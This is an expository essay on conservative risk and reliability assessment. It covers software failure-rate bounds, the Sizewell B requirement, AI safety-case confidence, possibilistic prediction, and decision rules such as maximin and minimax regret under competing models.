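| Confidence in the claim | Claimed limit on failure | Bound on the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00% |
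| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% |
| 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.10% |

Engineers who are 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 sometimes treat it as certain that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The table shows that this bound is ten times too optimistic. Bishop and colleagues warn that the conservative approach can be "very unforgiving" until experts add extensive evidence of operation without failure.

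Such evidence can greatly lower the floor. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the program then handles 1,000 real demands without failing, which rules out a program that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, because a program with that rate would pass all the tests fairly often but still fail often enough to matter. The tests reduce the bound from 1% to about 1.4 in 100,000. After n successful demands, a doubt of x adds only about x/(2.7n) to the bound.

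However, this calculation assumes that the tests represent real use and that someone would notice every failure. If there is a 1% chance that the tests omit the conditions in which the program fails, more tests of the same kind won't reduce that 1%. Simulated tests have this weakness whenever the simulator may be wrong. The result also depends on the initial 99%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. It also recalls an earlier result that, after engineers fix a fault, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix did not improve reliability than to restart the count of successful tests from zero.

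*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes using reviews and other checks to support a probability that the software has no faults. This corresponds to setting y to zero. The remaining doubt is the chance that a fault exists, and successful operation can show that any such fault probably causes failures only rarely.

Another way to deal with the floor is to relax the requirement, as happened at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The software protecting the reactor was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and later tests supported it with high confidence. Aviation has much less room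 to relax its requirements. Some flight-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, and an expert would need almost unattainable confidence to support that figure under the conservative formula.

Long arguments raise the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each supporting step must have a probability of at least 95%, and in practice most need a much higher one. If the conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each needs a probability of about 99.5%. The paper adds that 95% confidence may itself be too low when the stakes are high.

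### Is the chance of a flaw a guess?

Ord and colleagues accept that people usually cannot estimate accurately the chance of an unknown flaw, or the probability of harm if there is one. They argue that crude estimates are still enough to change how people should read a very low risk estimate. Suppose a reviewer will say only that each of these two probabilities is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A reported risk of 1 in a billion then becomes a risk between 1 in 90 million and 1 in 10,000. That range is very wide, but even its lower end is 11 times the reported figure.

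Leaving out the chance of a flaw still involves a guess. Thompson and Smith point out that anyone who presents simulation frequencies as real probabilities is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk of AI with NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, adds that risk managers commonly have to use rough expert judgements. They cannot wait for better numbers when doing nothing is also a choice.

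Others object that a flaw could mean the real risk is lower than the estimate. This is a fair point about moderate probabilities, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the real risk can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be higher by far more. A third objection is that, by this reasoning, no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In one of their examples, a possible flaw raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the original figure should stand, the average is still about one in 10 million.

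These replies justify rejecting an extremely low figure, but not replacing it with another low one. The first example came out at 1 in 10 million because it used a guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of harm given a flaw. Without evidence for that guess, the conservative bound is the reported risk plus the full chance of a flaw, or about 1 in 10,000.

### Answers without a single probability

A scientist can also report what could happen without saying how probable it is. The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have defended this approach, called *possibilistic prediction*, for climate science. Betz sorts outcomes into three groups: those that scientists have shown to be consistent with their knowledge, those they have ruled out, and those for which they have done neither. Scientists can't sort outcomes by simulation alone, because a wrong simulator can produce outcomes that could never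 occur and miss others that could.

A list of open possibilities would have helped with the earthquake off Japan, which the official forecasts had excluded, because planners would have known to consider it. But such a list doesn't show which possibilities deserve the most money, and it can't include a surprise that nobody has imagined.

Another option is to state the confidence in a probability separately. An operator learns more from "a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence" than from the combined bound of 1.1%. An operator whose program is known to fail 1% of the time needs a better program or a backup, but if there is a 1% chance that the whole assessment is wrong, checking the assessment may be the better use of money. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) separates these two kinds of doubt in an argument from tests. However, someone may copy the failure rate into a larger calculation and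 leave out the confidence. Bishop and colleagues note that the international standard IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its safety levels but does not cover confidence in those rates.

Confidence in an argument need not be a number. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine an argument's logic, its probabilities, the objections to it and the risks that remain. This makes weak points easier to find, but a verifier cannot turn a favourable review into an upper limit on the probability of harm.

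Thompson and Smith ask experts to judge how and when a model will fail. They use "Big Surprise" for an event that matters but that the model cannot simulate. Such an event invalidates the model's probabilities, which depend on the model being adequate. Weather forecasters can measure how often Big Surprises happen, but for climate projections, experts have to judge this from the model's known shortcomings and how well it reproduces the past. Thompson and Smith cite the IPCC's judgement that the climate models' 90% range had only about a two-thirds chance of containing the actual outcome.

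Experts can also say when a forecast is not worth using. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release funds. They found that heatwave forecasts for Pakistan were reliable enough to use several days ahead. For some other hazards, they expect to advise the charities to disregard the forecast and decide on social, economic and practical grounds.

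Expert judgement is most believable for large probabilities like the one in three implied by the IPCC's range. An expert who puts the chance of a Big Surprise at one in a million rarely has a record that could support the claim. Experts on a model may also overlook what it leaves out. If they put the chance of a surprise at 1% and cannot say what would follow, the bound on the probability of harm cannot be below 1%.

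### Choosing when several models are credible

People often have to act before anyone can tell which model is right. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how economists handle this with *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified if the available kind of data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range, but more data of the same kind would not narrow it to a single value.

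For example, an operator has records of 950 out of 1,000 missions, and two of the recorded missions ended in harm. If none of the 50 missing missions did, the overall rate is 0.2%. If all of them did, it is 5.2%. With a million missions and the same share of records missing, the range would still be five percentage points wide. Assuming the missing missions were like the others would give a single rate of 0.21%, but crews may be less likely to file a record after an accident. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

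He recommends treating climate models the same way, keeping every credible model instead of merging them into one projection. A decision-maker then needs a rule that works without probabilities for the models. *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best option under each model, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

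Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for £50 million. One credible model predicts no flood damage without the barrier, and another predicts £60 million of damage. The costs below are in millions of pounds.

| Option | Cost if the first model is right | Cost if the second is right | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

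Maximin leads to building the barrier, because its worst possible cost is lower. Minimax regret leads to doing nothing, because that could cost at most £10 million more than building, while an unnecessary barrier would waste £50 million. Someone willing to give the models probabilities could instead minimise the expected cost, and would build the barrier only if the second model had a probability above five sixths.

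Manski also shows that minimax regret can favour a mix of actions when a planner makes many similar choices. If 60 identical towns faced this decision, a planner using this rule would build barriers in 10 of them, and the avoidable cost would be £500 million whichever model was right. Under maximin, the planner would protect all 60.

Both rules would choose the barrier if the second model predicted more than £100 million of damage, or if a third credible model were added that predicted £200 million, however improbable someone thought it was. The result therefore depends heavily on which models count as credible. Manski says that the list contains only "known unknowns", and that decision theory does not try to deal with possibilities nobody has listed. Under minimax regret, one pessimistic model is not always enough to justify an expensive precaution, but neither rule protects against a hazard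 missing from every model.

### Conclusions that survive in neighbouring models

Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, proposes that an institution should certify a conclusion only if it holds in the current model and in every model close enough to count as a relevant alternative. In one example, a financial firm compares its expected loss in the worst 1% of cases with a limit of 100. Its current model gives 112, which is a breach, but the firm cannot certify that conclusion because a rival model gives 96. A breach is still possible, which may justify precautions or further tests.

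A claim's probability is not enough to determine whether it passes this test. Suppose there are five equally probable models, three of which count as close: the current one and two neighbours. A claim that is true in all three close models and false in the other two has a probability of 60%. A claim that is true only in the current model and the two distant ones also has a probability of 60%, but it fails the test because it is false in both neighbours.

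A claim that the risk of harm is below some limit passes the test if the upper probability over the neighbouring models is also below that limit. The test resembles Dethier's proposal to check a conclusion under other plausible assumptions. Assa adds separate standards for certification and precaution. A bank regulator can require larger reserves because a stress scenario ends in a chain of failures, without certifying that such a chain is under way. Assa also calls for a separate audit record of gaps in the assessment, such as missing evidence or a model that nobody has validated. A verifier could record that no one has tested a simulator for icy conditions, even if no known model predicts a crash.

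Someone still has to decide how far the neighbourhood extends, which Assa calls a governance decision about how much variation the institution will tolerate. A wide neighbourhood makes certification harder, but a narrow one can make a fragile conclusion look secure. Even a wide range of parameters can leave the equations unchanged. For example, a model without air resistance wrongly predicts that a skydiver's speed keeps growing, whatever positive strength of gravity it uses.
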